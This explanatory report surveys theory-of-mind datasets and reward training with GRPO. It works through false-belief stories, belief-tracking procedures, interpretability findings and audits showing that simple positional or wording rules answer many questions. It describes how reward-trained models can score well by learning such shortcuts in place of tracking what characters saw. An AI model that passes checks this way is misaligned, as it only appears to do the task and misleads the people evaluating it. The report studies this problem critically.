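# Belief tracking and answer shortcuts in language models trained by reinforcement learning on theory-of-mind tasks

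## False-belief stories and how models are trained on them

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and knowledge to others and to reason from them. Psychologists test it in children with short stories about a character who has missed something. Computer scientists borrowed these stories to test language models, and since 2025 several groups have also used them to train models by reinforcement learning. The model answers a question about what a character believes, a program compares the answer with the correct one, and training makes responses like the correct ones more likely. Accuracy on the stories rises sharply, but it is unclear whether the models are working out what each character saw or have picked up rules about position and wording that happen to give the right answers.

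*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a story from one of the public datasets that shows the difficulty. Brody enters the back room of a thrift store and moves a vintage typewriter into a cardboard box, while Lucas watches in secret. Evelyn comes in, then Lucas, and Evelyn moves the typewriter into a plastic storage bin. In which container will Evelyn search for the typewriter?

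The answer is the plastic storage bin. A model can find it by belief tracking, which means working out each character's belief from the events that the character witnessed or heard about. Here, Evelyn put the typewriter in the bin herself, and nobody has touched it since. A model can also find the answer by naming the last container in the text, which is a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answer on a dataset without using what the characters saw. Both methods give the same answer, so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used.

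If Evelyn then leaves and Brody puts the typewriter back in the cardboard box, she still believes it is in the bin, so the last-container rule gives the wrong answer. The meaning of a high score therefore depends on what proportion of a dataset's stories resemble this second version rather than the first. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found that simple rules like this answer most of the questions in several popular datasets.

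### Sally, Anne and the order of a question

All these stories descend from a puppet play that Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith showed to children in 1985, building on earlier work by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the children have to say where she will look for it.

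The correct answer is that Sally will look in the basket. The child has watched everything and knows that the marble is in the box, so the child must set that knowledge aside and answer according to what Sally believes. In the 1985 study, 23 of 27 typically developing children answered correctly. Children under four mostly name the box.

This is a false-belief story because something changes while a character is absent, so the character's belief no longer matches the facts. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) takes two requirements for such tests from earlier work in psychology by Quesque and Rossetti. First, the character's belief has to differ from what the respondent knows, because otherwise a respondent can pass by reporting the facts. Second, no simpler process, such as matching words between the question and the text, should be enough to produce the answer. The typewriter story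 fails both requirements because Evelyn's belief agrees with the facts and the last-container rule is enough to produce the answer. Like the child at the puppet play, a language model receives the whole story, including the parts that the character missed.

Researchers call the number of nested beliefs in a question its order. Suppose Sally looks back through the window on her walk and sees Anne move the marble from the basket to the box, but Anne does not notice her watching. A zeroth-order question asks where the marble really is, and the answer is the box. A first-order question asks where Sally thinks it is, and the answer is also the box, since she saw the move. A second-order question asks where Anne thinks Sally thinks it is, and the answer is the basket, since Anne does not know that Sally saw the move. Both of them know where the marble is, but Anne has a false belief about Sally's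 belief.

Beliefs can be nested further. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset that goes up to the fourth order, with questions such as "Where does Oliver think Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is?" Some datasets use questions about where a character will search for an object in place of questions about where the character believes it is, so "Where does Amelia think that Hunter searches for the jeans?" counts as second-order.

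### Six datasets

Research on training repeatedly uses six datasets, which differ in who or what writes the stories. This difference matters because a program that assembles stories from fixed sentence patterns tends to produce regularities that a model can exploit.

| Dataset | How the stories are made | Answer format | Highest order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | A program fills in sentence patterns | The name of a container | Second |
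| Hi-ToM | A program fills in sentence patterns, with five characters and up to three chapters | One of 15 options | Fourth |
| ExploreToM, raw | A language model proposes the setting; a program searches for the plot and writes it in fixed patterns | Yes or no, or the name of an object, container or room | Second |
| ExploreToM, infilled | A language model rewrites the raw story as natural prose | As for the raw stories | Second |
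| FANToM | A language model writes group conversations | Free response, choice of two, list of names, or yes or no | Second |
| OpenToM | A language model writes prose from a plot, and people revise it | Choice between two or three labels | Second |
| ToMATO | Two language models play characters in a dialogue | One of four options | Second |

ToMi, which Le, Boureau and Nickel published in 2019 in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, is the oldest and simplest of these datasets. Their generator records every character's beliefs as it builds a story and uses that record to classify the story as true belief, false belief or second-order false belief. It rejects surplus stories until the types are equally common. The stories are short, averaging just under nine lines and two containers, according to He and colleagues.

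Hi-ToM uses the same approach with longer stories. In each one, five characters enter a room, may move an object from one container to another, and leave one by one. This sequence can happen up to three times, and the average story has about 26 lines and seven containers. The script also inserts irrelevant sentences about, for example, a character losing a watch or liking a red box. In half of the stories, characters make deceptive claims about the object, publicly or privately, after leaving the room. Each story has five questions, one for each order from zero to four. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) notes that with 15 options, a random guess is correct about 6.7% of the time.

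The lies create a problem that ToMi does not have. In real life, whether someone believes a claim is a matter of judgement, but a program needs a fixed rule to compute the answer. He and colleagues chose the rule that a listener trusts a speaker who left the room later than the listener did, since the speaker may have more recent information. They attach this and other assumptions to each story. Part of the task on Hi-ToM is therefore to apply a stated rule, which is a somewhat narrower skill than judging what a person would believe.

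*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes ExploreToM, which uses a language model and a program to generate stories. The language model first proposes a setting with names, rooms, objects and containers that belong together. The program then composes the plot from a fixed set of actions, such as entering, leaving, moving an object or telling somebody something. For each action, the researchers wrote code that updates the state of the world and the beliefs of everyone involved, and the program uses this record to answer its questions. The stories can include characters who secretly witness an action, like Lucas in the thrift store, and characters who are present but distracted.

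The program builds stories a few actions at a time. It has a chosen language model answer questions about each partial story and gives priority to extending those on which the model does badly. The method is A* search, in which the cost so far is the model's accuracy and the remaining cost is an estimate of how likely the story is to meet the user's requirements, such as a number of characters. The resulting stories are hard for an untrained model, but a simple rule may still answer the questions correctly. Even the crudest rule works on the typewriter story, which comes from ExploreToM.

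A raw ExploreToM story is templated, meaning that its plain sentences follow fixed patterns. To make an infilled story, a language model rewrites the actions one at a time, in their original order, and a model acting as a judge checks after each step that the recorded beliefs still hold. In the thrift store story, infilling adds cardboard boxes against the walls, morning light through a grimy window and a creaking door, but the events stay the same. Sclar and colleagues use the raw stories for testing, because their answers are the most reliable, and the infilled ones for training. Lu and colleagues instead trained on raw stories and tested on both versions, which lets them check whether a model depends on the fixed sentence patterns. They can't use this comparison to check whether the model depends on the order of the events, because infilling doesn't change that order.

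FANToM uses small talk instead of stories. A language model wrote its 256 conversations, in which characters leave and come back. In one, Kailey goes for coffee while the others discuss Linda's dog, a golden retriever. The model being tested is asked what breed Kailey would think the dog is. She does not know, so a model that answers "golden retriever" has used information that she missed. Kim and colleagues ask six types of question about each such fact. Some ask for the belief itself, in free text or as a choice between two statements. Others ask the model to list everyone who knows the fact, or to say yes or no for each person. The answers all depend on who has the information, so a model that succeeds in one format and fails in another has probably not worked out who has it.

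Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *OpenToM*, argue that templated stories are so rigid that models can overfit to them, and that their characters act for no reason. In their own stories, one character has a motive for moving an object, and another may or may not notice the move. For example, Amy takes a rubber duck that Sam loves and puts it in her own backpack because she wrongly believes that Sam hates it. Models from OpenAI's GPT series wrote the prose for 696 such stories, and the researchers revised 17.8% of the drafts to remove phrases that gave answers away or overlapped heavily with the questions. OpenToM has questions about locations, consequences (is the duck now harder for Sam to get at?) and attitudes (how would Sam feel about what Amy did?). The last two kinds require some social common sense as well as a record of who saw what.

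*ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) differs most from the puppet play. It has two copies of a language model play characters with different goals and personalities. Before each line of dialogue, the model writes a private thought in brackets, beginning with words such as "I feel" or "I think that she wants". The researchers remove the thoughts from the dialogue so that neither character can read the other's, and use them as the correct answers to about 5,400 multiple-choice questions on beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge. The three wrong options are thoughts that the same character had at other points in the conversation. Because the answer key comes from what the role-playing model wrote, rather than from a program that computes each character's beliefs, it is less certain than ToMi's or Hi-ToM's but doesn't depend on their conventions.

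### Training with a reward for the right answer

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words and sampling from them. Supervised training raises the probability of the example texts it is given. In reward training, the model writes its own responses, a program checks the final answers, and training raises the probability of the responses that scored well. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) or reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT). "Verifiable" means that a fixed rule can determine whether an answer is right, without a human judge.

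The appeal of reinforcement learning comes from its success in mathematics and programming. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, point to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose reasoning improved when its developers rewarded correct answers. Researchers hoped that the same method would teach models to reason about other minds.

Lu and colleagues give the model a story, a question and an instruction to think first. It has to put its reasoning, called the trace, between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The prompt also states two assumptions: that a character witnesses everything up to the moment of leaving a room, and that a character can infer another's thoughts only if the two have shared a room or communicated. A program then adds up two rewards:

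- Format: +1 if the markers are in place, −1 if they are not.
- Answer: +2 if the format is correct and the answer matches the key, −2 otherwise.

A well-formatted right answer therefore scores 3, a well-formatted wrong answer scores −1, and any badly formatted response scores −3, even if it contains the right container. The program checks whether the answer contains the key, so "Evelyn will search in the plastic storage bin" counts as a match. It doesn't check the content of the trace, so a few filler words score the same 3 points as a careful account of who was in the room, provided a well-formatted right answer follows.

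The score still has to become a change in the model, and here Lu and colleagues, like Zhong and colleagues, use an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). Older methods train a second network to estimate how good a score to expect on each question. GRPO does without one. It has the model answer the same question several times and scores each response against the others in the group. In the usual form, a response with reward r gets the advantage

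A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

For example, if a group has eight well-formatted responses, four right and four wrong, each right response earns a reward of 3 and each wrong one earns −1. The mean reward is 1, and every reward is 2 away from it, so the standard deviation is 2. Each right response therefore gets an advantage of (3 − 1)/2 = +1, and each wrong one gets (−1 − 1)/2 = −1. The update then makes the right responses more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

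Suppose two of the four correct responses tracked Evelyn's belief through the story and the other two named the last container. All four get +1. The advantage also applies to the whole response, so the words of a muddled trace become more probable if its final answer is correct. GRPO can favour tracking over the shortcut only on questions where the shortcut fails, as in the version where Brody moves the typewriter back. There, the last-container responses earn −1 point each and fall below the group's mean. The reward formula doesn't reward belief tracking itself, so only the stories can encourage it.

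The size of a response's advantage depends on how many responses in its group are right. If only one in eight is right, its advantage is about +2.65 and the others get about −0.38 each. If seven are right, each gets about +0.38 and the one wrong response gets about −2.65. If all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Once a shortcut answers a question correctly every time, GRPO therefore stops pushing the model to replace it with anything better.

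To keep training steady, GRPO clips the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities, which limits how far one update can shift the probability. It can also penalize the model for drifting from its starting version, but Zhong and colleagues switched this penalty off for their text models because they found it unnecessary.

Zhong and colleagues give 1 point for the format and 1 for the answer, while Sarangi and Salam give 0.1 and 1. This difference disappears in a GRPO group of eight well-formatted responses, four correct and four incorrect, because dividing by the standard deviation turns any two distinct reward values into +1 and −1. Sarangi and Salam use a related algorithm, REINFORCE++, which compares each response with the whole training batch instead of its own group. A question the model always gets right can therefore still affect training if responses to other questions in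 the batch earn lower rewards. Under both algorithms, a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model tracked beliefs or used a shortcut.

Lu and colleagues trained five models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, ranging from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used 3,200 questions: 2,000 generated with the Hi-ToM script, from zeroth to third order, and 1,200 from raw ExploreToM stories. They left out ExploreToM's yes-or-no questions, where one answer was far more common than the other, and kept all their fourth-order questions for testing. Each model wrote 16 responses per question in each of two passes through the data, for a total of 102,400 responses.

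### Answer-only fine-tuning

To find out what the written reasoning contributes, researchers need a model trained on the same questions without it. They can get one through answer-only fine-tuning, which the papers call SFT (supervised fine-tuning). The model receives the story and the question, and training raises the probability of the correct answer, here "plastic storage bin". The model writes no reasoning trace, and training does not sample and score its responses. Lu and colleagues used the same 3,200 questions for SFT and reward training.

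The comparison is fair in one important respect, because both methods use only the answer key. Zhong and colleagues chose answer-only training for that reason. Training on written examples of good reasoning would require people or a stronger model to write them, and any advantage might come from the extra material.

If answer-only training does as well as reward training on a dataset, a model can evidently learn to answer the dataset's questions without writing out who saw what. This doesn't show that the model uses a shortcut, because it could keep track of what Evelyn and Brody saw in its internal computation and print only the name of the container, just as an adult can answer the Sally question without talking it through. Distinguishing these cases requires stories in which tracking and the shortcut lead to different answers.

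## How beliefs are tracked, step by step

The programs that compute the answers for ToMi, Hi-ToM and ExploreToM track beliefs mechanically, and a person with a pencil can follow much the same procedure:

1. Keep the true state of the world up to date, mainly where the object is.
2. For each event, write down who witnesses it. In Hi-ToM, people witness whatever happens in the room they are in, and on entering a room they see everything there.
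3. Change the beliefs of the witnesses and leave everyone else's alone.
4. Treat a message as an event that only its hearers witness, and decide whether the listener believes it.
5. For a nested question, go through the names in order. Start with the events that the first person knows about, keep only those that this person knows the next one knows about, and continue to the last name. The answer is the object's last location in the events that remain.

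Step 5 is usually simple. People in a room can see who else is there, so everyone present at an event knows that the others know about it too. Unless somebody is hiding or passing messages, step 5 means keeping only the events that happened while all the named people were in the room.

### The tomato story

Lu and colleagues print a one-chapter story from the Hi-ToM script. Ella, Mila, Benjamin, Gracie and William enter a TV room, where a tomato is in a red envelope. They leave one at a time, and some move the tomato before leaving. Later they all gather in a waiting room, where Benjamin tells Ella privately that the tomato is in the blue bathtub. The question is "Where does Gracie think William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks the tomato is?"

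The table gives each character's belief after each event. It leaves out two distracting sentences, about a lost phone and a cat.

| Event | Witnesses | Ella | Mila | Benjamin | Gracie | William |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tomato is in the red envelope | All five | envelope | envelope | envelope | envelope | envelope |
| Ella leaves | All five | envelope | envelope | envelope | envelope | envelope |
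| Mila moves the tomato to the blue bathtub and leaves | Mila, Benjamin, Gracie, William | envelope | bathtub | bathtub | bathtub | bathtub |
| Benjamin leaves | Benjamin, Gracie, William | envelope | bathtub | bathtub | bathtub | bathtub |
| Gracie moves the tomato to the red bucket and leaves | Gracie, William | envelope | bathtub | bathtub | bucket | bucket |
| William moves the tomato to the red envelope and leaves | William | envelope | bathtub | bathtub | bucket | envelope |
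| Benjamin privately tells Ella that it is in the bathtub | Benjamin, Ella | bathtub | bathtub | bathtub | bucket | envelope |

William leaves last and sees every move, so his column also shows the tomato's true location. In the last row, Ella believes Benjamin under Hi-ToM's trust rule because he left the room after she did. Lu and colleagues left that rule out of their training prompts, so their models could learn it only from which answers earned a reward.

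The reasoning starts with what Gracie witnessed, which is everything until she left. William was there for all of it. Benjamin missed Gracie's move to the bucket, and Ella also missed Mila's move to the bathtub. Leaving out those two moves puts the tomato in the red envelope, which is the answer. Benjamin's message doesn't change this because Gracie and William don't know about it.

This relies on the convention that people who leave a room assume nothing changes afterwards. When Gracie leaves William alone with the tomato, the answer key is based on her assuming that it stays in the bucket. A cautious adult might instead answer that she can't know where William now thinks it is.

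The red envelope is also where the tomato starts and ends up, so a correct answer can't show which method the model used, as with the typewriter. Lu and colleagues print responses from four trained models. Three answer "red envelope", but the quality of their traces varies widely.

### The earliest-departure rule

In the tomato story, all the characters start in the room together, leave one by one, and don't come back. For stories like this, leaving messages aside, the whole procedure reduces to finding where the object was when the first of the characters in the question left.

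The derivation is short. Let t(X) be the time at which character X leaves, and let L(t) be the object's location at time t. X witnesses an event only if it happens before t(X). Characters X₁ to Xₖ all witness it only if it happens before every one of their departures, which means before the earliest of them. The last location that they all know about, and know that the others know about, is therefore

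belief(X₁, …, Xₖ) = L(min(t(X₁), …, t(Xₖ))).

The order of the names doesn't affect the answer. "Where does Gracie think Ella thinks the tomato is?" and "Where does Ella think Gracie thinks the tomato is?" have the same answer because Ella leaves first. Adding a name either leaves the answer unchanged or changes it to where the object was at an earlier point in the story, which may help explain why trained models do so well on deeply nested questions.

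Zhong and colleagues describe a similar rule as a near-perfect shortcut on Hi-ToM. Their rule answers with the object's location at the time the outermost character leaves. If "outermost" means the first name in the question, this rule gives the wrong answer here, because the tomato is in the red bucket when Gracie leaves. It should also fail on many other questions, because He and colleagues choose the characters for each question at random, and the first one named often leaves after one of the others. The earliest-departure rule fits the near-perfect accuracy better and may be closer to what Zhong and colleagues' rule computed.

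Three things break the earliest-departure rule.

Using the object's location at the first departure can give the wrong answer when characters come back. In another Hi-ToM story that Lu and colleagues print, Oliver and Lily are in the playroom in each of the three chapters. When Oliver first leaves, a tangerine is in the blue pantry. In the last chapter both are back, and Lily is there when Oliver moves the tangerine to the red drawer. Tracking beliefs therefore gives the red drawer for where Oliver thinks Lily thinks the tangerine is, while the first-departure rule gives the blue pantry. The rule works for this story if it instead uses the last moment when all the named characters were in the room together.

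**Secret witnesses.** In the thrift store story, before entering the room, Lucas secretly watches Brody put the typewriter in the cardboard box. Lucas now knows where the typewriter is and knows that Brody knows, but Brody doesn't know that Lucas saw him. The order of the names matters again, and a record of who was in the room is no longer enough to find the answer.

**Messages.** Benjamin has just told Ella that the tomato is in the bathtub. Hi-ToM's speakers assume that their listeners believe them, so Benjamin thinks Ella thinks it is in the bathtub, but the rule wrongly gives the envelope.

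### When a rule is a shortcut

It is debatable whether the earliest-departure rule is a shortcut. It follows from facts about who saw what, and someone who had worked through the derivation could legitimately use it, much as people multiply length by width to find an area instead of counting squares. If a program computes a dataset's answers, that program is itself a rule that scores 100%, so the existence of an accurate rule can't be the whole objection.

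But a model could also learn the rule from thousands of rewarded answers without doing anything like the derivation. It would find which of the named characters left first and report where the object was at that point, even after Ella had walked back into the room.

On the original stories, this model is indistinguishable from one that tracks beliefs. A workable test is to edit the story. A model that tracks beliefs should change its answer when an edit changes the belief in question, and keep it otherwise. The table applies this test to the tomato story, with the same fourth-order question each time.

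| Change to the story | Tracking | Earliest departure | First location | Final location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | red envelope | red envelope | red envelope | red envelope |
| William moves the tomato to a green drawer instead | red envelope | red envelope | red envelope | green drawer |
| Ella leaves just after Mila, not before her | blue bathtub | blue bathtub | red envelope | red envelope |
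| Ella comes back before Benjamin leaves | blue bathtub | red envelope | red envelope | red envelope |
| Benjamin gives Ella his message in front of everyone | blue bathtub | red envelope | red envelope | red envelope |

A model can pass partially. For example, it might handle Ella's return correctly but ignore Benjamin's public message, which would mean it tracks what people see but not what they hear. How much a test reveals also depends on the edits, since the first two changes in the table would not expose a model that had learned the earliest-departure rule.

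The criterion applies to answers, so it does not specify where belief tracking happens. The obvious place is a written trace, but researchers have also found or built belief tracking elsewhere.

### Belief graphs outside the model

Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, moved the tracking into a separate program called SymbolicToM. This was before the work on reward training, when GPT-3 and GPT-4 still failed many ToMi questions. (Melanie Sclar later led the work on ExploreToM.)

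SymbolicToM keeps one graph of the true state and one for each chain of characters, such as what Bob thinks Alice thinks. The nodes are people, objects, containers and rooms, and the edges are relations such as "is in". The program reads the story a sentence at a time:

- Off-the-shelf language models work out the new state of affairs and find the old edges that it contradicts.
- The program adds the new edges to the true-state graph and counts every character connected to them as a witness. In practice, this means everyone in the same room.
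- It updates a chain's graph only if every character in the chain is a witness.
- It deletes outdated edges from the true-state graph last, so that it doesn't disconnect a witness before counting them.

Suppose the question is where Bob thinks Alice will look for the celery. The program picks the graph for Bob and Alice, collects the story sentences that correspond to it, and asks a language model "Where is the celery?", so the model never has to handle a nested belief. The drawback is memory use, because the number of graphs grows exponentially with the length of the chains. With five characters and chains of four names, the program would need 5⁴ = 625 graphs, although it could skip any that the questions don't require.

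With this help, GPT-3 Davinci's accuracy on ToMi rose by 38 percentage points to 92%. A smaller GPT-3 model, fine-tuned on 6,000 ToMi examples, reached 98.5%. Sclar and colleagues then rearranged ToMi's ordinary events into three new kinds of story, including ones with a third active character or several moves among four containers. The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell to 51%, 68% and 32%. GPT-4 scored 58%, 62% and 97% by itself and 100% on all three with SymbolicToM. By the criterion above, the fine-tuned model had learned something much narrower than belief tracking.

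SymbolicToM has no good way to handle someone like Lucas. He isn't in the room, so the program wouldn't count him as a witness. If it did, it would also update Brody's beliefs about Lucas, as though Brody had seen him watching. SymbolicToM also made more mistakes when the researchers paraphrased the stories, because the language models misjudged which facts a new sentence contradicted.

Even a tracker that makes no mistakes can give different answers from people when a story leaves something out. In one ToMi template, Ethan leaves the front yard for the kitchen, and then Oliver, still in the yard, moves an object from a basket to another container. ToMi's answer is that Ethan thinks the object is still in the basket. Sclar and colleagues asked 20 people, and 80% of the answers matched ToMi's when the object was a hat and the new container was a box. Only 20% matched when the object was an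 apple and the new container was a pantry, presumably because pantries tend to be near kitchens.

### Lookbacks inside the network

A language model can also track beliefs without writing anything down, using its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to the next word. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct does this. In their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The researchers ask what one character believes a container holds, and the model has to answer without writing out any reasoning first. If Bob can't see what Carla is doing, the right answer to what he believes the cup holds is "unknown".

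The model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has its own activations, which the network's layers update one after another. Attention lets a later token draw information from an earlier one. What Prakash and colleagues call a lookback is a particular way of doing this. The model makes two copies of a label and puts one beside some information in the story and the other at a later token. When the model needs the information, attention matches the two labels and brings it forward. They found three lookbacks:

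- **Binding lookback.** The model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. The activations at "beer" also carry the labels of Bob and the bottle. A question about Bob and the bottle puts the same two labels at the final token, and matching them retrieves the label "first drink".
- **Answer lookback.** The model uses the label "first drink" to retrieve the word "beer".
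- **Visibility lookback.** If the story includes the sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions", the model gives that sentence a label of its own. Later tokens use the label to retrieve information about Carla, so that Bob's beliefs now include the coffee. The researchers think that what they retrieve is Carla's label, but they are less sure of this part.

To test this account, the researchers copied activations from the model's run on one story into its run on another and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. The most telling test was of the answer lookback. In the original story, the right answer is coffee, the second drink. The other story has different drinks and presents the characters in the opposite order, and its right answer is tea, the first drink. When the researchers copied the final token's activations from the tea story into the coffee story after layer 56, the model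 answered "tea", so by then the activations contain the word itself. When they did this between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but not the right answer to either one. At those layers, the activations evidently contain the label "first drink" and not yet a word.

A similar test supports the visibility lookback. The researchers took a story in which a character can't see the other's actions and copied in activations from one in which the character can. Copying them at the visibility sentence in layers 10 to 23 changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink, as did copying them at the question and answer tokens after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when the activations were copied at both places, which is expected if the two copies of a label have to match.

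These labels record position, but the model's answer still depends on which character the question is about and what that character could see. The model therefore isn't using a shortcut like the last-container rule.

The evidence covers a small range of stories. Each experiment used 80 examples that the model already answered correctly. The stories have two characters, nobody moves anything after leaving a room or coming back, and the text states who can see whom. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the larger Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct showed the same pattern, but with three characters none of the three models reliably handled visibility. The study shows that a network can track simple beliefs silently. Most importantly for this report, nobody had reward-trained these models on such stories, and a model that has learned from rewarded answers may work differently.

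Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tested models closer in size to those that Lu and colleagues trained. In a typical item, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The model must say what colour Carol thinks the cup is. The researchers randomized who painted first, so a model couldn't succeed by repeating the last colour. Three models with 7 billion parameters answered correctly in either order. Qwen2.5-3B answered 87% of items correctly, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the painter Carol saw went first or last.

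In the 7-billion-parameter models, Steele and colleagues found that one part of the activations holds the colour and another part, at the question, selects whether to read out a character's belief or reality. When the model had to infer a belief from what a character saw, changing whom the character saw changed the answer in 99% of cases. When the text stated the belief, the same change had almost no effect. Both results are what we would expect if the models track beliefs. Preliminary evidence also suggests that, for nested beliefs, the models use the same part to hold the colour but a different one to select what to read out.

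This machinery may not be specific to minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one of the models in which Prakash and colleagues found lookbacks. They identified attention heads (units that move information between tokens) that respond when a character's belief no longer matches the world. Largely the same heads respond when a photograph no longer matches the scene it shows, and when a copied list in a Python program keeps its old values after the original changes.

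The researchers then adjusted these heads during false-belief questions, using the activity pattern from the photograph task. This pushed the model towards the alternative answer about as strongly as the pattern from the belief task did. The transfer was weaker in other directions. On the Python questions, the belief pattern had only 36% as much effect as the Python pattern. Sahin and colleagues therefore do not rule out that some computation is specific to beliefs. Under the criterion above, a model that uses such general mechanisms still tracks beliefs if its answers follow what the characters know when the story changes.

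## Positional and lexical rules that answer the questions

Reward training pushes a model towards belief tracking only on questions that simpler rules get wrong. Zhong and colleagues trained a model on Hi-ToM and noticed that it did better on the most deeply nested questions than on the easier ones, although its written reasoning made little sense. They traced this pattern to a simple rule about where the object is when a character leaves, then audited eight datasets for similar rules.

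### How the audit works

The audit has two parts, and a dataset fails if either part finds something. The main part looks for rules about the story and the question:

1. Draw a small sample of questions with their stories and correct answers, spread roughly evenly over question types, orders and answers.
2. Show the sample to a language model and ask it to propose rules that might give the right answers, such as naming the last location in the story or choosing the longest option.
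3. Write each rule as a short fixed program that learns nothing from the data.
4. Run the program on a separate set of questions and compare its accuracy with that of a guesser.

If there are N questions in the separate set, the accuracy of a rule h is

A(h) = (1/N) × Σ 1{h(x) = y},

where x is a story with its question, y is the correct answer, and 1{…} equals 1 when the rule gives that answer and 0 otherwise. The baseline is

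A₀ = max(1/K, A_majority),

where K is the number of possible answers and A_majority is the accuracy of always giving the most common one. Zhong and colleagues accept the rule as a plausible shortcut if A(h) − A₀ is at least 0.2 and a binomial test gives p < 0.05, which means that a guesser at the baseline would do this well less than 5% of the time.

On yes-or-no questions with balanced answers, for example, the baseline is 50% and a rule has to reach 70%. A rule that gets 14 out of 20 questions right meets the margin but fails the significance test (p is about 0.058). A rule that gets 70 out of 100 right passes both, so on a separate set of any reasonable size, the margin of 0.2 is the stricter requirement. Using separate questions also eliminates rules that only describe the sample. The researchers ran the procedure three times and flagged a dataset if any rule passed.

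The other part of the audit looks for cues in the wording. It takes simple features Z, such as the length of an answer option or the number of words it has in common with the story, and measures how much each one reveals about Y, the label that marks an option as correct or incorrect. The measure is mutual information:

I(Z; Y) = Σ p(z, y) log [p(z, y) / (p(z) p(y))].

If the feature and the label are independent, p(z, y) equals p(z) p(y), so every logarithm is zero and so is the total. Zhong and colleagues divide this total by the entropy of Y, which is the overall uncertainty about the label, so that 0 means no association and 1 means the feature determines the label. They then average over the features and flag the dataset if the average is 0.15 or more.

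Suppose two answers are equally likely and a cue points to one of them. If the cue is right 72% of the time, it scores about 0.15, and if it is right 85% of the time, it scores about 0.39. So for a single cue, the threshold is about as strict as the 70% in the example above. But averaging can hide a strong cue among weak ones. A dataset with one perfect feature and nine useless ones averages 0.1 and passes.

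### What it found

ExploreToM, FANToM, ToMi and Hi-ToM failed, while OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM and MuMA-ToM passed. The last two combine video with text. Zhong and colleagues report that the rules score over 10 percentage points higher on the datasets that failed than GPT-4o does without training. The table gives the main rules for three of these four datasets.

| Dataset | Rule | What the questions ask about | Accuracy where the rule applies |
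|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM | Name the only room in the story | Facts and beliefs | 98% |
| ExploreToM | Name the last container in the story | Facts and beliefs | 72% |
| ToMi | If the question contains "really" or "now", name the last container | Facts | 100% |
| ToMi | If the question contains "beginning", name the first container | Facts | 98% |
| FANToM | Say that a person knows something if the person's name is in the short version of the conversation | Who knows a fact | 85% |
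| FANToM | Reject the option that contains "does not provide" | Facts | 100% |

The only-room rule applies to 58% of the ExploreToM questions and the last-container rule to the other 42%. Together they are right on

0.58 × 0.98 + 0.42 × 0.72 = 0.568 + 0.302 = 0.87,

or 87% of the questions. Adding a rule that names the first container when a question asks about the beginning raises this to 91%.

These shares add up to 100% without including ExploreToM's yes-or-no questions, but Lu and colleagues report that "yes" is the correct answer to 22% of the dataset's questions and "no" to 4%. The audit's percentages therefore presumably cover only the questions that ask for a place. For the yes-or-no questions, the even simpler rule of always answering "yes" is right 85% of the time (22 out of every 26). If the audit's findings hold for the remaining 74% of the dataset, a program with these four rules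 would get roughly 0.74 × 0.91 + 0.22 = 0.89 of all the questions right.

In preliminary runs, Lu and colleagues found that this imbalance kept their models from learning correct reasoning patterns, so they left the yes-or-no questions out of training. The remaining questions were about rooms and containers, which is the kind the audit's rules answer well.

### Questions about facts and questions about beliefs

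Some of these rules are sound methods for the questions they answer. Naming the last container the apple was put in is the right way to answer where it really is, as is naming the first container when the question asks where it was at the beginning. These questions don't involve anyone's beliefs, so the rules would still work if the characters came and went differently.

Zhong and colleagues say that two rules reach 75% on the whole ToMi dataset without any belief tracking. But the rules as described cover only the fact questions, which are two of the six questions about each story. To reach 75% overall, a program would also need to get about 63% of the belief questions right. Guessing at random between two containers would bring it to only about two-thirds overall. The program must therefore use some better guess for the belief questions, which Zhong and colleagues don't describe. This weakens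 the case against ToMi, because the belief questions are the ones that matter here.

The SymbolicToM study gives better evidence that ToMi's belief questions have exploitable patterns, since the GPT-3 model fine-tuned on ToMi did far worse when the researchers rearranged the events. That model had probably learned something more elaborate than the two rules in the table.

FANToM's "does not provide" rule also concerns facts, and it comes from how Kim and colleagues built their questions. For each fact that a character missed, they had GPT-4 write one answer from the part of the conversation the character missed and another from the part the character heard. For the breed of Linda's dog, the first is "Linda has a golden retriever" and the second is a statement that there is no information on the breed. The model under test sees the whole conversation, so the informative answer to the factual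 question is always correct. A model can learn to reject the uninformative answer from its wording without learning anything about Kailey.

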